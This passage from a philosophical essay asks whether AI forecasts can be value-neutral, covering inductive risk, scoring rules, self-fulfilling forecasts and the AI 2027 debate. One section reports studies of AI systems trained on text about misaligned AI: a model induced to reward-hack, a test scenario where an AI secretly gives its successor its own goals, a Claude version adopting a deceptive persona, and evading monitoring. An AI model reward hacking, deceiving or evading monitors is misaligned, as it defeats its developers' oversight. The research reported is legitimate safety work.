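Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other kind. But he listed this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He conceded in a footnote that a practical choice might still arise in choosing a method for working out probabilities. He also admitted that physics textbooks don't look much like his picture of science,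 since they list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

Rudner's rejoinder is weaker than it looks if a probability is a degree of belief. Someone can be 60 percent confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident they are. But publishing a probability is an action that requires the forecaster to decide when to stop collecting evidence and how precisely to report the result.

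Those decisions do depend on practical consequences. Further work to find out whether the radiology figure should be 50 or 70 percent would help neither the student nor the hospital, since neither would act differently. Work that might move the figure past 90 percent would matter a great deal to the hospital. Caring about patients therefore gives a forecaster a reason to keep working, but not a reason to report a higher or lower number than the evidence supports.

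Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics had a point but still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her argument depends partly on the form in which advisers have to report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, reserves the word "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 percent. An author whose estimate is between 60 and 70 percent has to decide whether to use the word, and may well consider whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse. An AI forecaster who is free to write "60 to 70 percent" can avoid that choice.

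### Values that enter before the number

Douglas and the philosopher Eric Winsberg have a different objection to Jeffrey. They argue that value judgements have already influenced a probability by the time a scientist can report it.

Douglas's best-known example, from an article published in 2000, is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at slides of rat livers and recorded which ones had tumours. Some slides were borderline, and experts examining the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Calling every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while calling them all healthy risks exposing people to a poison. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the counts relies on those decisions, usually without knowing how the pathologists made them.

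Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can't serve as evidence themselves. For example, a scientist's hope that dioxin is safe is not a reason to classify a slide as healthy.

Winsberg makes his case with climate models. Teams of scientists have built these over decades, adding to one another's code, never with enough time or computing power to work on everything. They tended to work first on what they and their funders thought most important, such as average global temperature, and to leave other things, such as local rainfall, for later. Winsberg argues that nobody can now find every such decision and work out what the probabilities would have been if people had cared about different things. If he is right, Jeffrey's scientist can't give a value-free probability even with the best intentions.

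AI forecasting is younger, but it has a similar imbalance. Sarma and colleagues note that most methods are designed to predict when an AI system will first have some ability, and that few directly predict when people will use it or how society will change. Anyone who wants a probability for mass unemployment in 2035 has less work to draw on than someone who wants to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

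Winsberg's argument may do only limited damage to Jeffrey's position. Winsberg shows that models can be worse at predicting some things than others because of what their builders cared about, but it doesn't follow that the predictions lean the way the builders hoped. A modeller who has neglected rainfall can give a wide range for it. Choosing the width requires a judgement about how wrong the model might be, which is different from a judgement about how much droughts matter.

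When the evidence doesn't settle a choice, researchers can follow a convention instead of relying on moral values, or do the calculation both ways and publish both answers. The pathologists could have recorded doubtful slides in a separate category. Douglas could fairly reply that somebody must still decide which slides count as doubtful. But a mistake there would do less harm than calling a tumour healthy, because readers could see how many slides were in doubt.

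Douglas's argument is strongest when forecasters make many choices and don't record them, because readers can't rerun a forecast with different choices if they don't know what the original ones were.

### Can forecasters hedge their way out?

Gregor Betz defended value-free science against these arguments in a 2013 article, *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. Betz accepts that scientists who advise on policy can't wait for certainty, but he denies that they have to make uncertain claims, because they can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A scientist who can't defend a single figure for future warming can give a range, or describe what would happen if emissions stayed high, or report that nobody can yet rule out some outcome. Hanson hedges in the same way when he forecasts what would happen if ems came first, without claiming that they will.

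Whether a hedged claim is too vague to use, as critics often complain, depends on who is using it. Suppose our forecaster can't justify saying 50 percent and will only say that the probability is between 20 and 80 percent. The student's threshold of 10 percent is below the whole range and the hospital's threshold of 90 percent is above it, so both still know what to do. A third reader, who considers both kinds of error equally bad and so has a threshold of 50 percent, learns nothing useful. If the forecaster widens the range to between 5 and 95 percent, none of the three can use it.

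The main philosophical objection to Betz is that how much doubt is reasonable depends on the stakes, which is Rudner's fourth premise. Betz answers that scientists can hedge a claim until it is as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on regardless of the stakes. This works well for many claims about AI, such as what a group of experts said when asked, but less well for claims about catastrophes. Someone who would lose a thousand times as much by ignoring a true warning as by heeding a false one has reason to heed any warning with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being true, and few forecasters could show beyond reasonable doubt whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above or below that level.

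A forecaster in that position can still be neutral by saying that they don't know, though this may not be easy. Virmajoki observes in *The shining*, a 2026 paper on philosophy and futures studies, that policymakers often want one reliable forecast when researchers would rather offer several scenarios. If the forecaster gives in and picks a number, Betz's defence no longer applies to the forecast.

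### What scoring rules can and can't do

Jeffrey's scheme depends on forecasters reporting the probabilities they really believe. For some questions, a "proper" scoring rule can make this in their interest. A scoring rule is a formula that assigns points to a forecast based on the outcome, and it is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting their true belief.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It works as a penalty. A forecaster who reports a probability q pays (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone whose true belief is p therefore expects to pay

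> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

When the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 30 percent and 0.25 if they report 50 percent. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself, without squaring, someone who believed 30 percent would do best by reporting zero.

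The calculation doesn't depend on what the forecaster hopes will happen. If one person longs for AGI and another dreads it, but both think it has a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date, both get their best expected score by reporting 30 percent. Wishful thinking also lowers scores, at least over many questions, because forecasters whose beliefs are too high or too low do worse than those whose beliefs match how often things happen. Comparing forecasts with events can also expose errors that nearly everyone shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected slower progress.

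All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose a campaigner also benefits from publishing a higher number. Let b be the benefit of moving it from 0 to 100 percent, measured in the same units as the score, with smaller increases worth proportionately less, and let s be the probability that anyone will ever score the forecast. The campaigner's best report is then p + b/(2s). If b is 0.02, they will exaggerate by one percentage point when scoring is certain and by ten points when the chance of scoring is one in ten.

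This is a serious problem for forecasts of AGI, since many of the dates are decades away and people may never agree on whether it has arrived. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting platforms do well on short-term questions with precise wording. To ask about AGI, platforms have to choose a concrete event that will count as its arrival. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower definition probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

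The organisers of a forecasting contest also have to choose a scoring rule, and that choice can depend on how serious they consider different errors to be. If a disaster happens, the Brier penalty is almost the same for a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance (0.980) as for one who gave it 0.1 percent (0.998). Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. An organiser who wants forecasters to estimate small chances of disaster carefully therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Both rules reward honesty, but the organiser still has to decide which questions to ask.

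### Two questions about the end of human work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025, is a good test of these arguments. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and its forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

One question was about every task and the other about every occupation, and in both the machines had to work "better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

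Respondents predicted that full automation would come more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence, as they did in 2016 and 2022. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ, but they point out that only the question about tasks began by assuming that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

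In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have ignored the instruction and predicted when employers would adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues make the latter mistake when they write that the 2116 date requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

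The format of the questions also affected the answers. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the rest received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecasts reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years among people who supplied years and after 34 among people who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent after 24 years, in 2047.

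Other ways of combining the answers give very different results. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations and reports the median expert's probability. It finds that the median expert thinks full automation is 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. A reader with a threshold of 30 percent would act on the 2047 figure but not on the 2048 figure, though both come from the same survey.

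These are the early, half-hidden choices that Douglas and Winsberg describe, but it is less clear whether they are value judgements. Someone might weight the formats equally if they didn't know which was better and didn't care which way the answer moved. Grace and colleagues also published the results for each format, so a reader who disagrees can use a different weighting.

Choosing whether to ask about tasks or occupations is mainly a choice of question, and people make it according to what they care about. A parent wondering what work a child will find in 2060 may want to know about occupations. Someone afraid of human extinction may be interested in neither. A commenter on AI Impacts' *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)* objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody saw either milestone. Even defenders of value-free science expect values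 to influence which question is asked, and an honest answer to either question can still be neutral.

Problems arise when someone omits the definition and writes that experts expect human-level AI by 2047, or not until 2116. A campaigner for urgent regulation has a reason to quote the earlier date, while the later one suits a company that wants to avoid regulation. This is worse than the dispute over California's fast-food jobs, where the percentage and the number of jobs were both correct. If the two definitions describe the same event, 2047 and 2116 can't both be good estimates of the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, which was probably their most neutral option.

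### Newer surveys and newer definitions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about yet another target: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047.

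Those dates assume that the milestone will arrive before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely, so they don't confirm the 2047 in the older survey. An expert who held both median views would give the milestone only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The milestone's definition is also easier to meet in some ways than the older survey's, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machines to cost more than people. Forecasters who predict other milestones give much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

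To make its question scorable, the institute uses an unusual criterion, counting AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists. Forecasts can then be checked, but only against the panel's opinions. This difference has already caused confusion. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute had presented an earlier result as the probability of a "rapid" progress scenario. On average, the experts had actually predicted that 23 percent of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. Someone could expect a quarter of their colleagues to say so and still be sure that those colleagues would be wrong.

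Settling the question by a vote also brings back the premise that Jeffrey had tried to remove, because a panellist who has to say whether AGI exists can't answer "60 percent". A panellist who thinks a false announcement would cause panic may want stronger evidence than a colleague who is more afraid of a late warning, even if both have tested the same system and are equally confident.

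## Can a forecast be neutral if publishing it changes the outcome?

A scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. That assumption is safe for rain but less safe for AI, because the people who will decide what happens also read the forecasts. If a company's managers read that a rival will probably have AGI within two years, they may hire faster and test less. Social scientists call a published forecast's effect on the events it predicts "reflexivity". It gives forecasters some power over the outcome, and so raises the question of which outcome they want.

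The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his account, which *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes, "a false definition of the situation" leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false belief true. In Merton's example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating prophecy instead leads people to behave in a way that makes it false. For example, drivers who hear that a motorway will be jammed take other roads, and the motorway stays clear.

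### When a public forecast can still come true

A public forecast can be accurate despite reflexivity, even though publishing the forecast changes the outcome and correcting it changes the outcome again. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that an accurate forecast exists as long as people's response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon was writing about elections, where a published poll can attract voters to the leading candidate or drive them to the underdog.

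A forecast that consists of one probability can be accurate even if publishing it changes that probability. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability f that some AI company will release a powerful model this year without finishing its safety tests, and let R(f) be the real probability once the companies have read the forecast. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. So as f goes from 0 to 1, R(f) starts at or above f and ends at or below it. If R is continuous, the two must be equal for some value of f, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

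Say the response is

> R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f.

If people believe a published forecast f, the probability of such a release becomes 0.2 + 0.5f. The 0.2 is the risk that would remain if everyone expected no such release, and the 0.5f is the risk added by companies cutting corners because they expect their rivals to. A forecast of 20 percent is too low, because publishing it makes the real probability 30 percent. Publishing 30 percent makes it 35, and publishing 35 makes it 37.5. A forecast of 80 percent is too high, because publishing it makes the probability 60 percent. The only accurate forecast is 40 percent, the solution of f = 0.2 + 0.5f.

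A forecaster who dreads such a release and one who would profit from it must therefore both publish 40 percent to be right. The forecast can be value-neutral even though publishing it affects the risk. This is difficult in practice because the forecaster has to know how companies will respond, and nobody has measured anything like R for AI.

Scoring rules also stop working as intended. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who publishes 40 percent expects a penalty of 0.24, while one who publishes zero expects only 0.20, even though the forecast of zero is false. Publishing zero lowers the real probability to 20 percent, which makes the event less uncertain and so reduces the expected penalty.

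### When two forecasts are accurate, or none

Suppose that companies ignore any forecast below 50 percent and panic at any forecast of 50 percent or higher. The real probability is 10 percent if they ignore the forecast and 90 percent if they panic. A forecaster who publishes 10 percent will be right, and so will one who publishes 90 percent. We can't use evidence to choose between them, or the Brier rule, since the expected penalty is 0.09 in both cases.

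But the two forecasts have different consequences. A forecaster who knows how companies will respond and publishes a single number is choosing whether a dangerous release is unlikely or nearly certain. Tossing a coin to pick the number would still be a choice to accept an even chance of the worse outcome. The forecaster's record would look excellent either way, and nobody could tell from it that the other forecast would have been just as accurate.

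The forecaster could instead report how the probability depends on what companies expect, giving 10 percent if they expect little risk and 90 percent if they expect a lot. That forecast is accurate and doesn't depend on anyone's values. But readers will still form some expectation, and a journalist who puts only one of the numbers in a headline may determine what companies expect, and so which probability applies.

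If the response to a forecast changes abruptly and pushes the outcome away from what was predicted, no single forecast is accurate. Suppose a government steps in whenever the forecast risk is at least 50 percent, which cuts the actual risk to 10 percent, and otherwise leaves it at 80 percent. A forecast of 80 percent then lowers the risk to 10 percent, while a forecast of 10 percent leaves it at 80. The forecaster can be right only by giving one figure for if the government acts and another for if it doesn't. People who publish warnings are often in this position, and most would be glad if the response proved their forecast wrong.

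Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", a framework that Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2020. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo and his colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. With the linear response above and the Brier rule, a forecast of 40 percent is stable and a forecast of zero is optimal.

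They also proved that a company that keeps retraining its model on new data will approach a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. The response in the linear example is weak enough because its coefficient, 0.5, is less than 1, so the sequence 20, 30, 35, 37.5 approaches 40. The step response does not meet this condition.

In 2022 Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of "performative power", which is how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rules make it best to publish a forecast that is very close to accurate, but that this is impossible in general for questions with more than two possible answers. Scoring rules can remove the incentive to publish a false forecast, but they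 can't determine which of two accurate forecasts is better for the world.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. Making a chip takes machines and materials from many suppliers, so a firm that planned for slower progress than the roadmap would be late, and one that planned for faster progress would lack the equipment. In 1996 Moore said that the forecast had become more or less self-fulfilling, because everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they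 didn't keep pace with it.

It is hard to know how much the forecast itself contributed. Chipmakers were competing and would have made smaller components anyway. Nobody can show that Moore's prediction would have been false if he had kept it to himself, so it doesn't clearly fit Merton's definition. Publishing a target helped firms coordinate, but only on things they were able to build. Roadmaps from the early 2000s projected processors running at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but typical processors that year ran at around 3, because faster ones would have overheated.

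Few people objected on moral grounds to Moore's law helping to bring about the progress it predicted, since most people wanted cheaper computers. A self-fulfilling forecast is more troubling when it predicts a catastrophe.

### The dispute over publishing AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write that their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not "a recommendation or exhortation". They also hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same decision and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. In a note beside the two endings, they say they think slowing down is better than racing, but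 don't endorse many of the other choices in either branch.

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected to trying to predict AI outcomes accurately, which she called "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She developed the argument in a conversation that the magazine Reboot published as *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In her view, the authors' credentials and the smooth story make the events seem inevitable, especially to readers new to AI. She asked why, if they hoped the scenario would not come true, they didn't draw attention to the points where people could change it. A friend of hers who worked on AI safety had found the scenario discouraging.

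According to Huang, Kokotajlo answered that the team didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people influence events privately. Huang thought he probably underestimated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited and released everything together.

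She was probably right about the scenario's influence. About a million people visited the site within weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance was among the readers. The scenario was also meant to start a conversation, which it couldn't have done if nobody had acted on it. But Kokotajlo could fairly reply that a scenario can affect public debate without making AI companies move any faster. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years.

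A more specific worry is that forecasting a race between the United States and China encourages one. A contributor to the forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggested, without giving evidence, that *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay urging the US to stay ahead of China, may have had this effect. *AI 2027* is less likely to make racing attractive, because AI kills nearly everyone in its race ending. An official who believes the whole scenario has a strong reason to slow down. But an official who accepts that China will race, and doubts that AI systems will turn on people, could take it as a reason to go faster.

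Readers' reactions to *AI 2027* also caused its authors problems unrelated to racing. In a Q&A on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader reported that most people they knew who took the forecast seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair". One of the team replied that they were going to write a "playbook" for governments and companies, and that many things could and must be done.

The team's organisation published its recommendations in July 2026, 15 months after the forecast. It called for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the new scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

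Publishing the forecast and the recommendation separately follows Friedman's division between positive and normative work. It also protects the forecast from the suspicion that its authors chose the dates to sell a plan. But as Huang pointed out, it left readers for more than a year with a detailed account of the danger and much less detail about what to do.

Huang's argument is strongest if the race resembles the step response. Each government may be more willing to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In that case, either a forecast of a race or a forecast of an agreement could come true if widely believed, and aiming for accuracy wouldn't favour one over the other. Huang complained that coordination plays very little part in the happier ending of *AI 2027*. But nobody knows whether the two governments would respond this way, and her only evidence that the scenario made things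 worse is her own impressions and one friend's discouragement.

Huang and her interviewer instead wanted a forecast that readers could use. They suggested something like a choose-your-own-adventure book, with many paths and a clear account of which decisions lead to which paths. *AI 2027* has one main fork, where a committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect AI system. Huang found it bleak that two people's votes should determine the fate of humanity. A version with more forks would be a set of conditional forecasts, and could be as value-neutral as a single prediction. It would also be much longer and require estimating the effects of decisions that nobody has yet made.

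### Forecasts as training data

Forecasts of AI can also influence the AI systems themselves. Companies build a language model by first training it to predict text, then training it to behave as an assistant. The text used in the first stage, called pretraining, includes novels about murderous robots, research papers on deception, and *AI 2027*. If most of what a model has learned about AI is about systems turning against people, it might behave that way when someone tells it that it is an AI. This would be self-fulfilling misalignment, since researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

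Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned about this in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), which he wrote under the name TurnTrout. A month later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggested that companies could filter "AI doom" text out of their training data, though this might make models less capable.

In an earlier small experiment, Anthropic researchers gave one copy of the company's model Claude extra training on fake documents describing Claude as a frequent "reward hacker", meaning a system that gets high scores by exploiting flaws in a test. They trained another copy on documents describing Claude as well behaved. The first copy then cheated more, but the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that this tendency dropped sharply after any further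 training that addressed the model's behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the effect in pretraining. They trained four language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with nearly all discussion of AI removed, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human intelligences. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

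They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One of these came from *AI 2027*. In the original passage, an AI called Agent-4 is designing its successor and wants the successor to be loyal to Agent-4. In the test, the model had to choose between giving its successor the developers' goals and secretly giving it its own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the added documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they showed whether the effect spread. These are the percentages of misaligned choices:

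| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI clearly affected the models' behavior. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points in scenarios that matched the documents, and not at all in the others. The resulting rate of 51 percent is close to what random choice would produce, so it looks more like indifference than a preference for the misaligned choice. Adding good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to scenarios without matching documents.

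The differences partly survived further training. After Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in later training.

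The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each. The models also chose between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent over days. The filter removed fiction, news and research as well as forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between 45 and 31 percent came from forecasts alone.

### How much could one scenario matter?

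The AI 2027 team says that anything they write is "a drop in the ocean", and the experiment's results support this. If *AI 2027* were 100,000 tokens long, the experiment's documents about misaligned AI would equal about 50,000 copies of it, and they raised the rate of misaligned choices by at most six percentage points. Even counting the articles and arguments that a famous scenario inspires, its direct effect on an ordinary training run is probably tiny.

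Their other main argument is that pretraining matters much less than the later stages, in which companies reward the behaviour they want. They cite Claude as evidence, because it mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained and not like a robot from a film. The gap between 34 and 9 percent is evidence against the stronger versions of this claim, though companies use far more elaborate training methods than Tice and colleagues did.

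Some kinds of text may have an outsized effect. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own published experiments, probably because it had been trained on the transcripts. The company needed extra measures to stop this. The transcripts referred to Claude by name. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that a future system might recognise itself in the project's scenario if it proved eerily accurate.

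### Would silence be more neutral?

In the comments on Turner's post, Kokotajlo asked for a disclaimer saying that people should change how they train AI, not what they say about it. He worried that critics would use the idea to dismiss anyone who warned about AI. Turner at first declined. He argued that whether people should have written such text was an empirical question, and that public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and companies did nothing about it. He later added a disclaimer saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions and that their silence would make no real difference among trillions of other tokens.

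Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that silence would hardly ever have been right. If text about misaligned AI is harmless, writing it does no damage. If ordinary human text can make AI misaligned, people need to discuss the danger in order to know that they should filter the data. Silence would help only if misaligned AI were the only dangerous subject, and it is too late for silence because people have been telling stories about misaligned AI since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Randall treats the danger as all or nothing, although the experiment suggests that the amount of text matters. But his argument does show that the people who stay silent may be the ones who would have noticed the problem.

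Companies would do better to leave documents out of their training data, label them, or add examples of AI behaving well than to ask people to keep quiet. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding such examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, though this lowered scores on standard tests of ability by a few percentage points. Forecasters don't need to make their predictions more cheerful, which would break value-neutrality for a benefit that companies can get with openly synthetic text. The case for withholding details of how companies monitor their models is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model without those details would have to work out how to evade the monitoring, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch.

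With human readers, silence doesn't remove the forecaster's influence either. In the step example, if companies already expect a dangerous release, silence leaves the risk at 90 percent, when publishing an accurate forecast of 10 percent might have lowered it. If companies expect no such release, silence keeps the risk low. In both cases, a forecaster who understands how companies will respond makes a choice about the outcome by staying silent, as they would by publishing. Silence also leaves the subject to other forecasters, including companies that raise money by predicting that AGI is near.

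## Do forecasters' values bias their forecasts in practice?

Forecasters who never think about their influence can still let their values affect a forecast through desirability bias, the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists have looked for this bias since the early 1950s and have had more trouble finding it than most people would expect.

### Do people expect what they want?

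In a classic experiment published by Francis Irwin in 1953, people saw a pack of ten cards, heard how many were marked, and guessed whether the next card drawn would be marked. In some rounds a marked card won a point and in others it lost one. People guessed "marked" more often when it would win. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this line of research in 2007 and found the effect reliable with cards, but saw little good evidence that wanting an outcome makes people give it a higher probability. When the odds are even, someone who has to guess yes or no is just as likely to be right if they guess the outcome they want, while someone asked for a probability can just say 50 percent.

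Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu tested whether people overestimate the probability of outcomes they want. In experiments published in 1995, people looked at a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of them. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money. When the researchers asked about football's World Cup instead, people who stood to gain from a team's victory did rate its chances higher. But a team's rated chances also rose when the researchers merely called it "the team of interest", with no money attached, so attention rather than desire may have caused both increases.

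The bias shows up more clearly when people care about the outcome. In 2012 Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked American football fans to predict the winner of one game, for a prize of $5 or $50. Fans of a team were much more likely to pick it than neutral fans were, even with $50 at stake. The bias seems even stronger among voters. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in US presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. That ratio overstates the effect of their preferences, since supporters of a candidate tend to have friends who are supporters too. Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay avoided this problem before the 2016 election by showing 900 Americans evidence about who would win. People revised their beliefs more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted,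 whether or not it fitted what they had expected.

Skill with numbers may not make the problem worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret made-up data about gun control and found that those who were best with numbers were also the most partisan in their reading. But in 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large national sample.

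Forecasters can also bias their forecasts deliberately. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel forecast a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 percent of the time. The forecasters knew this, but viewers get angrier about unexpected rain than about unexpected dry weather, so the channel published a higher probability than its forecasters believed. This is an example of inductive risk affecting a published probability, and it was discovered only because the forecasts could be checked against the weather every day.

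Conditions favour bias in AGI forecasting because the evidence is ambiguous, people feel strongly about the subject, and the answer may not be known for decades. But the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast some of the earliest dates for an event they dread, whereas simple wishful thinking would have led them to forecast late ones. They might have other wishes, such as wanting their warnings to matter, but a theory explains little if it can account for both early and late dates by choosing a suitable wish afterwards.

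### Are policy disputes mostly about predictions?

Friedman conjectured that disinterested people disagree about policy mostly because they predict different consequences. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba came close to testing this directly in 1998. They surveyed labour and public-finance economists at 40 leading American research universities about their positions on various policies, their best estimates of the relevant quantities, and their values, such as how far to trade efficiency for equality. The economists' positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

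This is evidence against Friedman, but it isn't decisive. A single number is a crude measure of what a person expects from a policy, and crude measures correlate weakly with anything else. Still, these specialists had tenure and access to the same journals, so they were about as close as one can get to the informed, disinterested citizens he had in mind.

The dispute over AI risk seems at first to fit Friedman's view better, because the two sides make very different predictions about an outcome both would hate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

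Eleven participants were "concerned" and eleven were "skeptics". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

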